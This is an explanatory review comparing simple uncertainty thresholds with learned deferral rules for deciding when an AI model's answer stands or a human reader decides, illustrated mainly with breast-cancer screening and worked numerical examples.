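# Simple uncertainty thresholds and learned deferral: transparency, validation and robustness

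## What a referral rule does

A referral rule determines, for each case, whether an AI system's answer stands or a person decides instead. Referral is also called deferral, rejection or abstention. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970. An ordinary classifier returns an answer for every input, even when it is likely to be wrong, and in medicine a wrong answer can do serious harm. A referral rule lets the system keep the cases it handles well and pass the others to someone who may do better. The same methods can also send hard inputs from a small model to a larger one, as Soen, Thobaben and colleagues point out in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026).

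In the Dutch breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an alternative that Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested on 41,469 past exams. An AI model estimates the probability of malignancy for each exam and how uncertain that probability is. When the uncertainty is low, an exam with a low probability counts as normal and no radiologist looks at it, while a high probability leads the programme to recall the woman for further tests. All other exams go to the two radiologists as before.

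The reader is the person who decides the referred cases (here, a pair of readers). Retained cases are the exams that the AI decides without a reader. The referral rate is the share of all exams that go to a reader. In the Dutch simulation, the AI retained 38% of exams, so the referral rate was about 62%.

This arrangement uses one threshold on the probability to decide whether to recall the patient, and another on the uncertainty to decide whether the AI or the reader handles the case. RSNA gives two examples of how the uncertainty threshold works. A 67-year-old woman with an invasive cancer had a malignancy score of 40, too low for the AI alone to recall her, but her uncertainty of 0.86 was high enough to refer the exam to the radiologists. A 52-year-old with an early cancer had a malignancy score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough to count as certain, so the AI would have missed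 her cancer.

### From a probability to a score

An uncertainty score is one number per case that tells how unsure the model is. The simplest way to get one is to compute it from the probability that the classifier already produces. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, who compared referral rules on photographs of the retina, use the formula

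u = 1 − 2|s − 0.5|

where s is the probability that the model gives to disease. The formula measures how far s lies from 0.5, doubles that distance, and subtracts the result from one. For s = 0.9 the distance is 0.4, the doubled distance 0.8, and u = 0.2. For s = 0.55 the distance is only 0.05 and u = 0.9. A probability of 0.1 also gives u = 0.2, because the direction in which the model leans makes no difference to the score.

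A threshold rule refers every case whose uncertainty score u exceeds a fixed number. With a threshold of 0.4, it refers exactly the cases where s lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the exam with s = 0.9 stays with the AI and the exam with s = 0.55 goes to the reader. Lowering the threshold widens this band and raises the referral rate.

Other formulas include one minus the highest class probability and the entropy of the class probabilities, which is greatest when all classes are equally likely. With only two classes, the choice among the three hardly matters. All of them rise as s approaches 0.5 from either side, so they put the exams in the same order, and any threshold on one has a matching threshold on the others that refers exactly the same exams. With three or more classes, the orders can differ. Hendrickx and colleagues note that the order is mostly what matters, because a threshold rule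 can work with scores that are badly off as probabilities, as long as the doubtful cases rank above the safe ones.

The formula assumes that doubt is greatest at 0.5, but screening programmes may well recall women at much lower probabilities. If recall starts at s = 0.1, an exam with exactly that probability is on the boundary between recall and no recall, yet its u is 0.2, which looks safe. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, avoid this problem by setting the band's lower and upper cut-offs separately on German screening data. Exams below the lower cut-off count as confidently normal, those above the upper cut-off count as confidently suspicious, and the radiologist's decision holds for those in between.

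Some screening systems set a threshold on the risk of cancer rather than on the model's uncertainty. cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) includes the abstract of a Spanish trial in which the AI alone assessed low-risk exams as normal and radiologists read all the rest. Under this threshold, an exam with s = 0.98 goes to the radiologists even though the model's uncertainty is very low. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) also studies a rule that can only dismiss exams. When an exam consists of several images, the rule uses the highest score among them, so the AI dismisses the exam only if every image scores below the threshold.

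A second family of scores measures how much several predictions for the same image vary. One way to get these predictions is to use an ensemble, a set of networks of the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. Each network outputs a probability for the exam, and the uncertainty score is the variance of these probabilities, which is close to zero when the probabilities are similar.

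Approximate Bayesian networks make several predictions per image by treating the network's weights (the numbers it learned in training) as uncertain. The program draws one version of the weights at random, runs the image through it, and repeats. MC dropout does this by switching off a random part of the network on each run. SWAG fits a bell-shaped distribution to the weights the network had at different points in training and draws from that. Wundram and Baumgartner took ten predictions per image for all methods of this kind.

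The two families can give conflicting results for the same exam. If ten networks all return 0.55 for one exam, their variance is zero, the lowest possible spread score, while u for their average is 0.9. If five networks return 0.3 and five return 0.8 for another exam, the average and u are the same, but the variance is 0.0625. Every network's output marks the first image as ambiguous, whereas the outputs for the second image conflict. Which exam a programme would rather refer depends on whether its readers interpret ambiguous images better than the model does, which neither score measures.

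A score computed from class probabilities can also miss unfamiliar cases. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish between referring a case because it is ambiguous and referring it because it is unlike anything in the training data. An ordinary classifier learns how labels depend on images but little about which images are common, so it can return a probability near one for an image from a scanner that was not in its training data. This matters because of shift, which is a difference between the cases used to build a rule and those it is now applied to. New scanners, new software, other patients or another hospital can all cause it. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found an example in British data. Google's mammography system flagged 10.9% of women for recall when the images came from a newer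 Hologic scanner, against 6.3% for an older model from the same manufacturer. Their threshold governs recall, but a referral threshold can have the same problem, since a change in the images can move the scores while the threshold stays the same. Retuning means choosing a new threshold for the new conditions without changing the model.

### Rules learned from past cases

A learned rejector is a function trained on past cases to decide whether to refer. Its training data often include how human readers did on those cases, so it can take into account the readers' accuracy, which an uncertainty score does not. Suppose two exams both have s = 0.55, and the model has a 55% chance of being right on each. Radiologists are right 90% of the time on the first and 50% of the time on the second, which is a type of image they find very hard. The reader advantage, which is the reader's chance of being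 right minus the model's, is 0.35 for the first exam and −0.05 for the second. A threshold on u refers both exams, but a rejector with enough records of past readings could learn to refer only the first.

Soen and colleagues write the aim of such training as a cost to minimise:

average of [(1 − r) × model's loss + r × reader's loss] + c × referral rate

Here r is 1 if the rule refers the case and 0 if it does not, a loss is the penalty for a wrong answer, and c is the penalty for a referral, which can represent the radiologist's time, for instance. Each case therefore adds the loss of whoever decided it. The literature calls this learning to defer when the formula includes the reader's loss, and learning to reject when it omits that loss and so does not model what happens after a referral. Papers do not always follow this naming. Wundram and Baumgartner call both of their learned methods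 deferral, but the training formulas they give contain a fixed penalty for referral and nothing about any reader.

Learned rejectors also differ in when they are trained. A one-stage rejector is trained together with the classifier, usually by adding an extra class. A screening model, for example, chooses among "normal", "cancer" and "refer", and a single loss function penalises both errors and referrals. A two-stage, or post-hoc, rejector is fitted to a finished classifier, which stays unchanged. Wundram and Baumgartner test a two-stage method whose first stage is an ensemble. A small second network takes the ensemble's probabilities and two measures of entropy, and returns either a diagnosis or a referral.

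When the classifier and rejector are trained together, the classifier does not need to fit cases it will never decide. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that dropping such cases from training can improve its performance on the rest. In staged training, the classifier cannot benefit in this way because it is finished before anyone knows which cases will go to the reader. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) bounds the gap between joint and staged training by the ratio of the rejector's complexity to the classifier's. A flexible classifier paired with a simple rejector therefore loses little from staged training. Such a classifier can fit the reader's cases and still fit its own well.

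The drawback is that the model has to be retrained. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that some large models take days or months to train, so anyone who already has a working classifier will prefer to leave it alone. A hospital that buys its AI from a vendor usually can't retrain it at all. One-stage rejectors are also hard to adjust. Wundram and Baumgartner had to retrain the model with a different cost parameter to change the referral rate, and they trained ten versions to cover the range. The two-stage method of Soen and colleagues applies a threshold to a learned score for each case, so its referral rate can be changed without retraining.

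A learned rule may thus end in a threshold too. It differs from the threshold rule in the number it compares with the threshold, which comes from a second round of learning and which nobody can work out by hand from s. Elaborate training can also produce a simple threshold rule. Shafie and colleagues repeatedly recalculate their dismissal threshold while the classifier trains, and add a penalty when the scores of cancers move towards it. The resulting rule compares one score with one number.

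### Error against referral rate

The usual way to judge a referral rule is to plot the error rate on retained cases against the referral rate. In a hypothetical example, an AI reads 1,000 exams and gets 50 wrong, so the curve starts at 5% with no referrals. The rule then refers the 200 exams with the highest scores, which include 30 of the 50 errors. The AI retains 800 exams with 20 errors, so the error rate is 2.5% at a referral rate of 20%.

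If the rule had picked its 200 exams at random, it would have caught about 10 errors and left 40 among the other 800, the same 5% error rate as with no referral. Random referral gives a flat line, and a useful score has to produce a curve below it. A perfect score would refer the 50 errors first and bring the error rate to zero at a referral rate of 5%. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, says the curve's position depends on the model's base error rate and the quality of the ranking. So a low curve may come from a good classifier with a mediocre score.

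Many papers plot the same information in other forms. Some put coverage, the share of retained cases, on the horizontal axis, which reverses the direction of the curve. Others plot accuracy, so a good curve rises. Wundram and Baumgartner plot balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on healthy and on diseased eyes, because only about 3% of their images show glaucoma. Disease is even rarer in the Dutch screening data, which contain 366 cancers in 41,469 exams. A model that called every exam normal would have an error below 1% but would miss every cancer.

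Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, distinguish selective risk, which divides the errors on retained cases by the number of retained cases, from generalized risk, which divides them by all cases. In the example, these are 20 out of 800 (2.5%) and 20 out of 1,000 (2%). Selective risk is the figure to give a patient whose exam the AI has retained, but it becomes erratic at high referral rates. When only 20 exams are left, one confident mistake brings it back to 5%. Traub and colleagues show that the area under the selective-risk curve, a popular summary figure, therefore gives such mistakes too much weight.

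Neither version includes any information about the reader. Suppose the reader gets 10 of the 200 referred exams in the example wrong. With the AI's 20 errors, that makes 30 in 1,000, or 3%, which is better than the 5% of the AI alone. If the referred exams are hard for people too and the reader gets 40 wrong, the total is 60, or 6%, and the programme would have done better with no referrals. The curve shows the same 2.5% error on retained exams in both cases. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, by Konuk, Welch and colleagues, adds that such a curve, taken at face value, makes referring everything look best, because the error on retained cases keeps falling as the AI retains fewer of them.

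Konuk and colleagues count all errors, by the AI and the readers together, at each referral rate. The joint curve starts at the error of the AI alone and ends at the error of the readers alone. A random referral score gives a straight line between the two. With a good score, the curve dips below both ends, and its lowest point marks the best referral rate for that model with those readers. Drawing the curve requires the readers' answers on the same cases that the model has seen. Konuk and colleagues had these answers for ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 66 doctors, about 14 of whom assessed each exam.

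If the reader matters this much, a rule that ignores the reader seems to leave something out, and the main attraction of a learned rejector is that it can take the reader into account. But it is harder to explain. Anyone can state a threshold on u and check it on a single exam with pencil and paper, whereas there is no comparably short way to say why a second network fitted to past readings referred one woman and not another. Researchers disagree about when, for which readers and at which sites the more complicated rule is worth the loss of clarity. Soen and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple score-based rules fail when the experts are specialised or the data have shifted. Wundram and Baumgartner start from nearly the opposite hypothesis about shift, that a rule trained on one set of cases will hold up worse on unfamiliar images than a plain measure of uncertainty.

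## The case for a single threshold

A hospital that adopts a threshold rule can state its whole referral policy in one line: refer every exam with uncertainty u above 0.4. A committee can approve that line, and the software can store it with each decision and its score. Anyone who later asks why an exam never reached a radiologist only has to compare its score with the threshold. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) describes such a rule for a language model that handles clinical cases. The choice of threshold depends on operational constraints and appetite for risk, which managers and clinicians can settle without knowing how the network works.

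A threshold of 0.4 may refer a tenth of exams with one model and half of them with another. The committee is therefore approving a threshold, a formula for the score and a version of the model, which together still fit on one line.

### Lowering the threshold only adds cases

Let R(t) be the set of cases referred at threshold t, that is, every case x with score u(x) > t. If t′ is lower than t, any case in R(t) has u(x) > t > t′, so it also belongs to R(t′). The sets are therefore nested. This proof requires only that each case has one fixed score.

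If a screening programme lowers its threshold from 0.5 to 0.4, only exams with scores above 0.4 and up to 0.5 move from the model to a radiologist. Radiologists still read every exam they would have read under the old threshold, and anyone checking the effect of the change knows which exams to look at.

Unlike changing a single threshold, raising the penalty for referrals in training can reduce their number and still send readers exams that the AI used to keep. Suppose a rejector can use only one feature of an exam. It can refer either all 100 exams of dense breasts, on which readers would make 20 fewer errors than the AI, or 200 other exams, all from an old scanner, on which readers would make 28 fewer. If training counts each referral as 0.05 errors, the net gain is 20 − 5 = 15 for the dense breasts and 28 − 10 = 18 for the old scanner, so training picks the scanner. Doubling the penalty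 changes the gains to 10 and 8, so training picks the dense breasts. The number of referrals halves, as intended, but the AI used to keep all 100 of the exams that now go to a reader.

The example works only because the rejector is so limited. Soen and colleagues restate Chow's result that, for a fixed classifier and an ideal rejector, the best rule refers a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the reader's by at least c. Under that rule, lowering c also only adds referrals. Real training falls short of this ideal, sometimes badly. Wundram and Baumgartner found that lowering the referral cost sometimes reduced their one-stage method's referral rate on corrupted images. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) tried to make an AI keep 20% of a set of images by adding a penalty to the training loss for missing that target. The AI kept none of the images with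 a penalty weight of 1 and all of them with a weight of 50, and a search between those weights did not converge.

Nesting means that lowering the threshold never reduces the reader's workload, but it doesn't determine how much the workload grows. In Wundram and Baumgartner's comparison, many uncertainty scores were close to zero, and a small step in the threshold sometimes sent every remaining image to the reader. The nesting also holds only for a given set of cases, since a shift in the data can change the scores while the threshold stays the same.

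Nesting also doesn't guarantee that the AI will do better on the cases it keeps. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that accuracy on retained cases never falls as the rule becomes stricter if and only if the AI is, on average, no more accurate in any band of confidence than on the cases above that band. Suppose an AI retains 800 exams with 20 errors, or 2.5%, and the 100 least certain exams contain only one error. Referring those 100 gives the readers more work and raises the AI's error rate on the remaining exams to 2.7%, or 19 errors in 700. Doku found violations of the condition in film recommendations when the test data came from a later period than the training data. A confidence score based on how many ratings the system had seen violated the condition as often as random abstention did.

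### Shortcuts

A learned rejector's training loss depends on which cases it refers, so it can learn any referral pattern that lowers the loss, including one that has little to do with where the classifier errs. Wundram and Baumgartner think this happened to their two-stage rejector, which mostly referred images with glaucoma whether or not the classifier would have diagnosed them correctly. They argue that a plain uncertainty score can't go wrong in this way, because the classifier is trained only to diagnose correctly and its loss doesn't depend on which cases are referred.

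Doku provides some support for this, having trained classifiers to spot exceptional cases, defined as those on which a recommender had made large errors. The classifiers' score on a common measure of ranking quality, where guessing scores 0.5, fell from 0.71 on the training data to 0.61 or 0.62 on three kinds of shifted data. A model's past mistakes apparently make unstable training data. But the study's rating-count score, which was not trained on mistakes, also failed under drift.

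The argument also has a limit, because it rules out only the additional shortcut that comes from training on referrals. The classifier can still learn shortcuts about the disease itself. If most cancers in the training data came from one hospital, whose images carry a small marker, the classifier may give images without the marker a probability near zero. Their u is then low, so the threshold rule does not refer them, and the marker determines who sees a radiologist even though no referral rule was trained.

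A score that avoids that shortcut can still be poor. MC dropout is also trained without referrals, yet in Wundram and Baumgartner's main test its accuracy on retained images fell steadily as the referral rate rose.

### Doing without records of readers

A threshold rule needs no record of readers' decisions. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, saw the need for such records as a structural flaw of the learned deferral methods of the time. Their example is payment fraud, where a model decides on most purchases and human analysts review perhaps 5%, those the model is least sure about. The methods needed an analyst's verdict on every training case, so a company would have had to pay for thousands of reviews it had no other use for. Its existing logs were little help because they held verdicts only on hard cases, and a model of the analysts fitted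 to those cases may not hold for easy ones. For the same reason, nobody could update a learned rejector from the records it produced in use.

Leitão and colleagues had several other complaints:

- With a team of n analysts, the methods needed everyone's verdict on every case, which divides the team's capacity by n.
- The methods ignored capacity, so an analyst who was better than all the others would get every case.
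- Joint training leaves the classifier useless on the cases meant for people. It can't advise the analysts on them, and it can't take over when the analysts are away.
- Nobody learns whether a declined purchase was fraudulent, so there is no true label against which to judge the analyst who declined it. This is the problem of selective labels.
- Fraudsters and analysts both change over time, and the methods modelled neither.

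They also asked for more attention to fairness, but this doesn't support using thresholds, because the work they cite shows that rejection rules can widen existing gaps between groups.

Later work has made the most progress on capacity and joint training. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, train the classifier separately and fit a single model of the whole team's accuracy, with the analyst's identity as one of its inputs. A solver then assigns cases within capacity limits that the company can set on the day. The method needs only one analyst's verdict per training case. With teams of nine simulated analysts, it cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) instead handles capacity during training, by setting a target for the share of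 cases that the AI decides alone.

The objection about logs has been harder to answer. The method of Alves and colleagues still needs a human verdict on every training case. Nguyen and colleagues treat missing verdicts as unknowns and estimate them during training, but their experiments removed verdicts at random, whereas a real log lacks human verdicts on the cases where the model was confident. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) comes closer, with a policy that learns during use from the delayed answers to its own referrals. For selective labels, *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) presents a method that learns from the observed reward of whatever action a person took, though it assumes that people decided every past case.

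*Learning to Defer to a Population* adapts to a new reader from a small set of examples without retraining. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) tracks a reader whose accuracy varies over time, but so far only with simulated readers.

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, still object to the labelling that learned deferral requires and to the retraining when a team changes. Their alternative uses conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of plausible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The AI handles cases with one label in the set, and cases with several go to whichever reader has been best at telling those labels apart. On images of skin lesions with simulated readers, this took 840 labels per reader, against 8,000 for the learned methods. Bary and colleagues also identify amounts of data at which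 learned deferral becomes preferable.

A hospital can run a plain threshold without readers' answers, but it still needs them to draw the joint error curve of Konuk and colleagues. Without that curve, it can't tell whether it has chosen a good threshold.

### Learned scores have cut-offs too

Other learned rules, like that of Soen and colleagues, also end in a threshold. According to Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, most methods compute a reject score k(x), which is high when the reader is more likely to be right than the model, and refer the case when k(x) exceeds a cut-off. To refer 20% of cases, developers set the cut-off at the 80th percentile of scores on validation data. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, subtract the highest class score from the score for "refer". They train for a cut-off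 of zero on this difference and move it to get other referral rates.

The same proof of nesting holds when k replaces u. Wundram and Baumgartner chose to retrain their one-stage method for each referral rate, but the method does not require it. A network with an extra class for referral already outputs the numbers that Mozannar and colleagues subtract.

Decisions are just as easy to log when deferral is learned. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a text classifier that answers yes, no or "to be decided" and learned the third answer from labelled examples. The thresholds stay outside the model, and the system records them with the model version, probabilities and outcome for every case, so a reviewer can replay the decision.

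Nguyen and colleagues object that setting a cut-off afterwards is impractical, because it requires the scores of all test cases before the system can decide on any of them. This is a fair criticism of ranking the test set, but it doesn't apply when the cut-off is a percentile taken from validation data, the method Palomba and colleagues describe.

Any fixed score with a cut-off gives a single number to set and nested sets of referred cases, however the score was produced. These two properties remain good arguments against rules that developers adjust through a training cost. They also count against some of the methods proposed in response to Leitão and colleagues, which lack the fixed score per case that the proof requires. In the system of Alves and colleagues, whether a case goes to an analyst depends on the other cases competing for the same analysts. In that of Mou and colleagues, the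 score depends on how the reader did on recent referrals. Lowering the cut-off there produces more referrals, which changes the reader's record and therefore the scores later in the day, so a case that the old cut-off referred may now stay with the AI.

Even where the sets are nested, a learned cut-off may be less safe to move. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge that a jointly trained classifier can have a high error on the cases meant for the reader, and raising the cut-off gives the classifier some of those cases. They offer an extra training term that makes the classifier fit all cases. Soen and colleagues do not change the classifier, but their theoretical guarantees hold only for one cost and its corresponding threshold. In experiments, their scorer also did well at other thresholds.

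The only remaining difference between a reject score and an uncertainty score is that the reject score comes from training on referrals. The shortcut argument is therefore only a reason to distrust this training until someone has checked what the rejector learned.

The value of collecting readers' answers depends on how much their accuracy varies between cases. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), which introduced learning to defer, includes a short proof that if the reader's loss is the same on every case, the training objective reduces to that of ordinary rejection. Each referral then incurs the same loss, equal to the reader's loss plus the penalty c. If the reader is wrong 10% of the time on every kind of exam and c is 0.05, the best rule refers an exam when the model's chance of error exceeds 0.15. If the model's probabilities are accurate, this rule is a threshold on one minus the highest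 class probability, and records of individual readings could not improve it. If the reader's accuracy varies between kinds of exam, the best cut-off also varies, so no single threshold is best for all of them.

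## The case for a learned rejector

A referral is worth making when the reader improves on the model by more than the referral costs. To make this exact, take an exam x on which the model is right with probability m(x) and the reader with probability h(x), and let c be the penalty for a referral. If the AI keeps the exam, the expected cost is the model's chance of error, 1 − m(x). If the reader decides, it is 1 − h(x) + c. Referring the exam therefore changes the expected cost by

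m(x) − h(x) + c

which is negative exactly when h(x) − m(x) > c. The left side of this inequality is the reader advantage. The total cost is the sum of the costs of the separate exams, so applying this test to each exam gives the lowest total that any referral rule can reach with this model and this reader.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove this for cascades, where a small model passes some inputs to a larger one. Their proof uses only the second decider's chance of being right, so it also applies to radiologists. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, had already proved the c = 0 case for human experts. Jitkrittum and colleagues also show that each exam another rule treats differently increases the expected loss, measured in errors, by the absolute difference between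 its reader advantage and c. With c = 0.05, wrongly keeping an exam with a reader advantage of 0.06 adds 0.01 to the loss, while wrongly keeping one with an advantage of 0.40 adds 0.35.

A programme with a fixed number of radiologist hours and no obvious price per referral should rank its exams by reader advantage and refer from the top until the hours run out or the advantage reaches zero. With several readers, the model's chance of being right is compared with that of the best reader for that exam. Mou and colleagues show that if a reader's accuracy changes over time, the comparison should use their current accuracy.

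Nobody can observe m(x) or h(x) for a single exam, so every practical rule relies on estimates. A threshold rule uses the model's confidence as an estimate of m(x) and ignores h(x).

### When confidence is enough

If confidence ranks exams by the model's real accuracy, m(x), a confidence threshold refers the exams with the lowest m(x) first. The optimal rule refers those with the highest h(x) − m(x) first. If both orders are the same, the two rules refer the same exams at every referral rate and make the same number of errors. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove this in Lemma 4.1.

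A reader who is equally accurate on every exam meets the condition, because subtracting m(x) from a constant only reverses the order. The lemma also covers readers whose accuracy varies. If the model does better on one exam than on another, the two orders agree on this pair as long as the reader's accuracy rises by less than the model's. For example, if the model's accuracy falls from 97% to 70% between an easy exam and a hard one while the reader's falls from 98% to 90%, the reader advantage grows from 0.01 to 0.20, and a threshold still correctly refers the hard exam first. This may be why thresholds work so well in many cascades, where the larger model is usually better on all kinds of input.

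The lemma concerns the model's true chance of being right, which may differ from its reported confidence. *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the extra loss this difference can cause. It defines the calibration error as the average gap between the confidence a model reports and its actual accuracy at that confidence. If the second decider's expected loss is the same at every level of confidence, the expected loss with a suitable threshold exceeds that of the best decision at each level by at most the calibration error. An average gap of 0.03 therefore causes at most three extra errors per 100 exams.

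That comparison is with rules that use only confidence. A rule that also accounts for where the reader is strong may do better still, because the reader's advantage over the model can vary widely among exams with the same confidence.

### A thousand cases

The following hypothetical programme has 1,000 exams of three kinds.

| Kind of exam | Number | Model right | Reader right | Reader advantage |
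|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 97% | 95% | −0.02 |
| Type B | 100 | 70% | 95% | 0.25 |
| Type C | 100 | 65% | 60% | −0.05 |

The model alone gets 776 + 70 + 65 = 911 exams right, and the reader alone gets 760 + 95 + 60 = 915. Suppose there is time to refer 100 exams. Assuming the model's confidence matches its accuracy, a threshold rule refers type C, where the model is least sure, and the total is 776 + 70 + 60 = 906, which is 5 fewer than if the programme had referred nothing. A rule that ranks exams by reader advantage refers type B and gets 776 + 95 + 65 = 936. This is 30 more than the threshold rule gets, with 25 coming from giving the reader type B and 5 from leaving type C with the model.

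The usual curve shows the AI's error rate on retained cases and leaves out the reader's errors, so using it to compare the rules would favour the wrong one here. The AI makes 54 errors on 900 retained exams (6.0%) after the threshold rule refers type C, and 59 (6.6%) after the other rule refers type B.

If the reader is instead right 95% of the time on every exam, the reader's advantage is 0.30 on type C and 0.25 on type B. Both rules then refer type C and get 776 + 70 + 95 = 941 exams right. The threshold rule has gone from harmful to optimal because the reader changed, while the model and the threshold stayed the same.

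With the original reader, referring more cases can recover part of the loss. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold at the overall accuracy of the second decider, which is 0.915 in this example. That threshold sends types B and C to the reader and gives 776 + 95 + 60 = 931 correct decisions. This is still five fewer than the rule based on reader advantage, and it takes twice as many referrals.

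No single confidence threshold can refer type B and keep type C, but two cut-offs could, by referring only exams with a confidence between, say, 0.68 and 0.80. A rejector could learn this band without access to the images. If the model's confidence were 0.68 for both types, the rejector would need other inputs to separate them. The rejectors of Jitkrittum and colleagues take all of the small model's class probabilities, which can indicate the kind of image as well as the model's uncertainty.

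### Estimating the reader advantage

The most direct way to learn the optimal rule leaves the classifier unchanged. For each past exam with a known diagnosis, a developer records a target of 1 if the reader was right and the model wrong, −1 if the model was right and the reader wrong, and 0 otherwise. The average target over exams like x is h(x) − m(x), the reader advantage. A small network trained to predict the target under squared error estimates this advantage, because the average minimizes squared error. The learned rule refers an exam when the estimate exceeds c. Jitkrittum and colleagues study this method, among others, and prove that the learned rule's cost exceeds the optimal rule's by at most twice the root-mean-square error of the estimate.

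If the errors of the reader and the model on type B are independent, the target is 1 on 28.5% of exams, −1 on 3.5% and 0 on the remaining 68%. Each target carries little information, so the rejector needs many readings to estimate their average of 0.25.

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and rejector together instead. Counting the system's errors directly makes a poor training loss, since a small change to the network's weights usually changes no decisions and so gives training no direction. They replace the count with a smooth loss. The network has one output for each diagnosis and an extra one for "refer", and the softmax function turns these outputs into positive shares that add up to one. For an exam with true diagnosis y, the loss is

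−log p(y) − [reader right] × log p(refer)

where p(y) is the share of the true diagnosis, p(refer) is the share of the referral, and the bracket is 1 if the reader was right on this exam and 0 if not.

The class term, −log p(y), is the standard loss for training a classifier. It is zero when the true diagnosis has the whole share and grows without limit as that share approaches zero. The referral term does the same for "refer", but only on exams that the reader got right. When the reader was wrong, only the class term applies, and training lowers the share for "refer" because it reduces the share left for the true diagnosis. When the reader was right, both terms apply and compete, because a larger share for one leaves less for the other.

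To find where this competition settles, average the loss over exams like x. The log share of each diagnosis i then has a weight equal to its probability P(i), and the log share of "refer" has the weight h(x). A weighted sum of this kind is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights. The probabilities of the diagnoses add up to 1, so all the weights add up to 1 + h(x), and the best shares are

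p(i) = P(i) / (1 + h(x)) and p(refer) = h(x) / (1 + h(x)).

Both shares have the same denominator, so "refer" has the largest share exactly when h(x) exceeds the probability of the most likely diagnosis. This is the optimal rule for c = 0. A loss whose minimum gives the optimal decisions is called consistent.

In the 1,000-case example, assume that there are two possible diagnoses and that no classifier could do better than the stated accuracies. For type B, the weights are 0.70 and 0.30 for the diagnoses and 0.95 for referral, a total of 1.95. Dividing by that total gives the likelier diagnosis a share of 0.36 and "refer" a share of 0.49, so the exam goes to the reader. For type C, the likelier diagnosis gets 0.41 and "refer" gets 0.38, so the exam stays with the AI. The easy exams also stay with the AI, but the margin is narrow, at 0.497 to 0.487. A slightly inaccurate network could refer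 all 800, in which case there would be 16 fewer correct answers and most of the time the AI was supposed to save would be lost.

Consistency is guaranteed only with unlimited data, a network flexible enough to represent the best shares, and no penalty for referrals. A developer who wants fewer referrals might keep the trained network and require a larger lead for "refer" over the best diagnosis. At the loss's minimum, this lead in the raw outputs is the logarithm of the ratio of h(x) to the highest class probability. It therefore ranks exams by the ratio of the two probabilities, while the optimal rule ranks them by the difference. An exam with a model accuracy of 50% and a reader accuracy of 70% has a ratio of 1.40 and a difference of 0.20. An exam with accuracies of 70% and 95% has a ratio of 1.36 and a difference of 0.25. The raw outputs rank the first exam higher for referral, even though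 referring the second would improve expected accuracy more.

Solving the formula for the reader's accuracy gives h(x) = p(refer) / (1 − p(refer)), from which a developer could compute the difference. But a trained network can give "refer" a share of 0.6, which would make the reader's accuracy 150%. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) traces this flaw to placing diagnoses and readers in one softmax, and finds that it gets worse with more readers. Adding ten identical copies of one radiologist should not change which exams are referred, but each copy adds a term to the loss and shrinks every share. If six of eight readers are right on an exam, that exam counts seven times as much in training as it would for an ordinary classifier. Exams that most readers get right tend to be easy, so training concentrates on the ones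 where the choice matters least. The paper's alternative keeps the softmax for the diagnoses and gives each reader a separate output between 0 and 1, which estimates that reader's accuracy directly.

Putting the charge for referrals into the training loss causes a different problem. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues show in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that it adds a term rewarding the network for giving some probability to every diagnosis, including wrong ones. If an exam's diagnosis is certain but the reader is sure to get it wrong, then with 100 possible diagnoses and a charge of 0.1, the probability that minimises the loss falls from 1 to 0.10 for the correct diagnosis and is 0.009 for each wrong one. Such small margins are easy to lose when training data are limited, and the classifier underfits. With two diagnoses, the probabilities would be 0.92 and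 0.08, so a yes-or-no screening model is much less at risk. Narasimhan and colleagues propose training without the charge, estimating the reader's error, and adding the charge only when comparing that error with the classifier's. A programme can then change the charge without retraining the classifier.

### What joint training adds

Even with perfect estimates of m(x) and h(x), the classifier may be the wrong one to pair with this reader. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example with two groups of patients and a classifier that can only draw a straight line between healthy and ill. The reader is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained alone is fitted to all the patients and separates healthy from ill poorly in both groups. A classifier trained only on the smaller group could fit that group, and the rejector could send everyone else to the reader.

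To encourage this, they multiply the class term by a weight α on the exams the reader got right. At α = 1 the loss is unchanged, and at α = 0 it does not reward the classifier for diagnosing those exams. In their simulations of the two groups, only α = 0 produced the desired division of labour.

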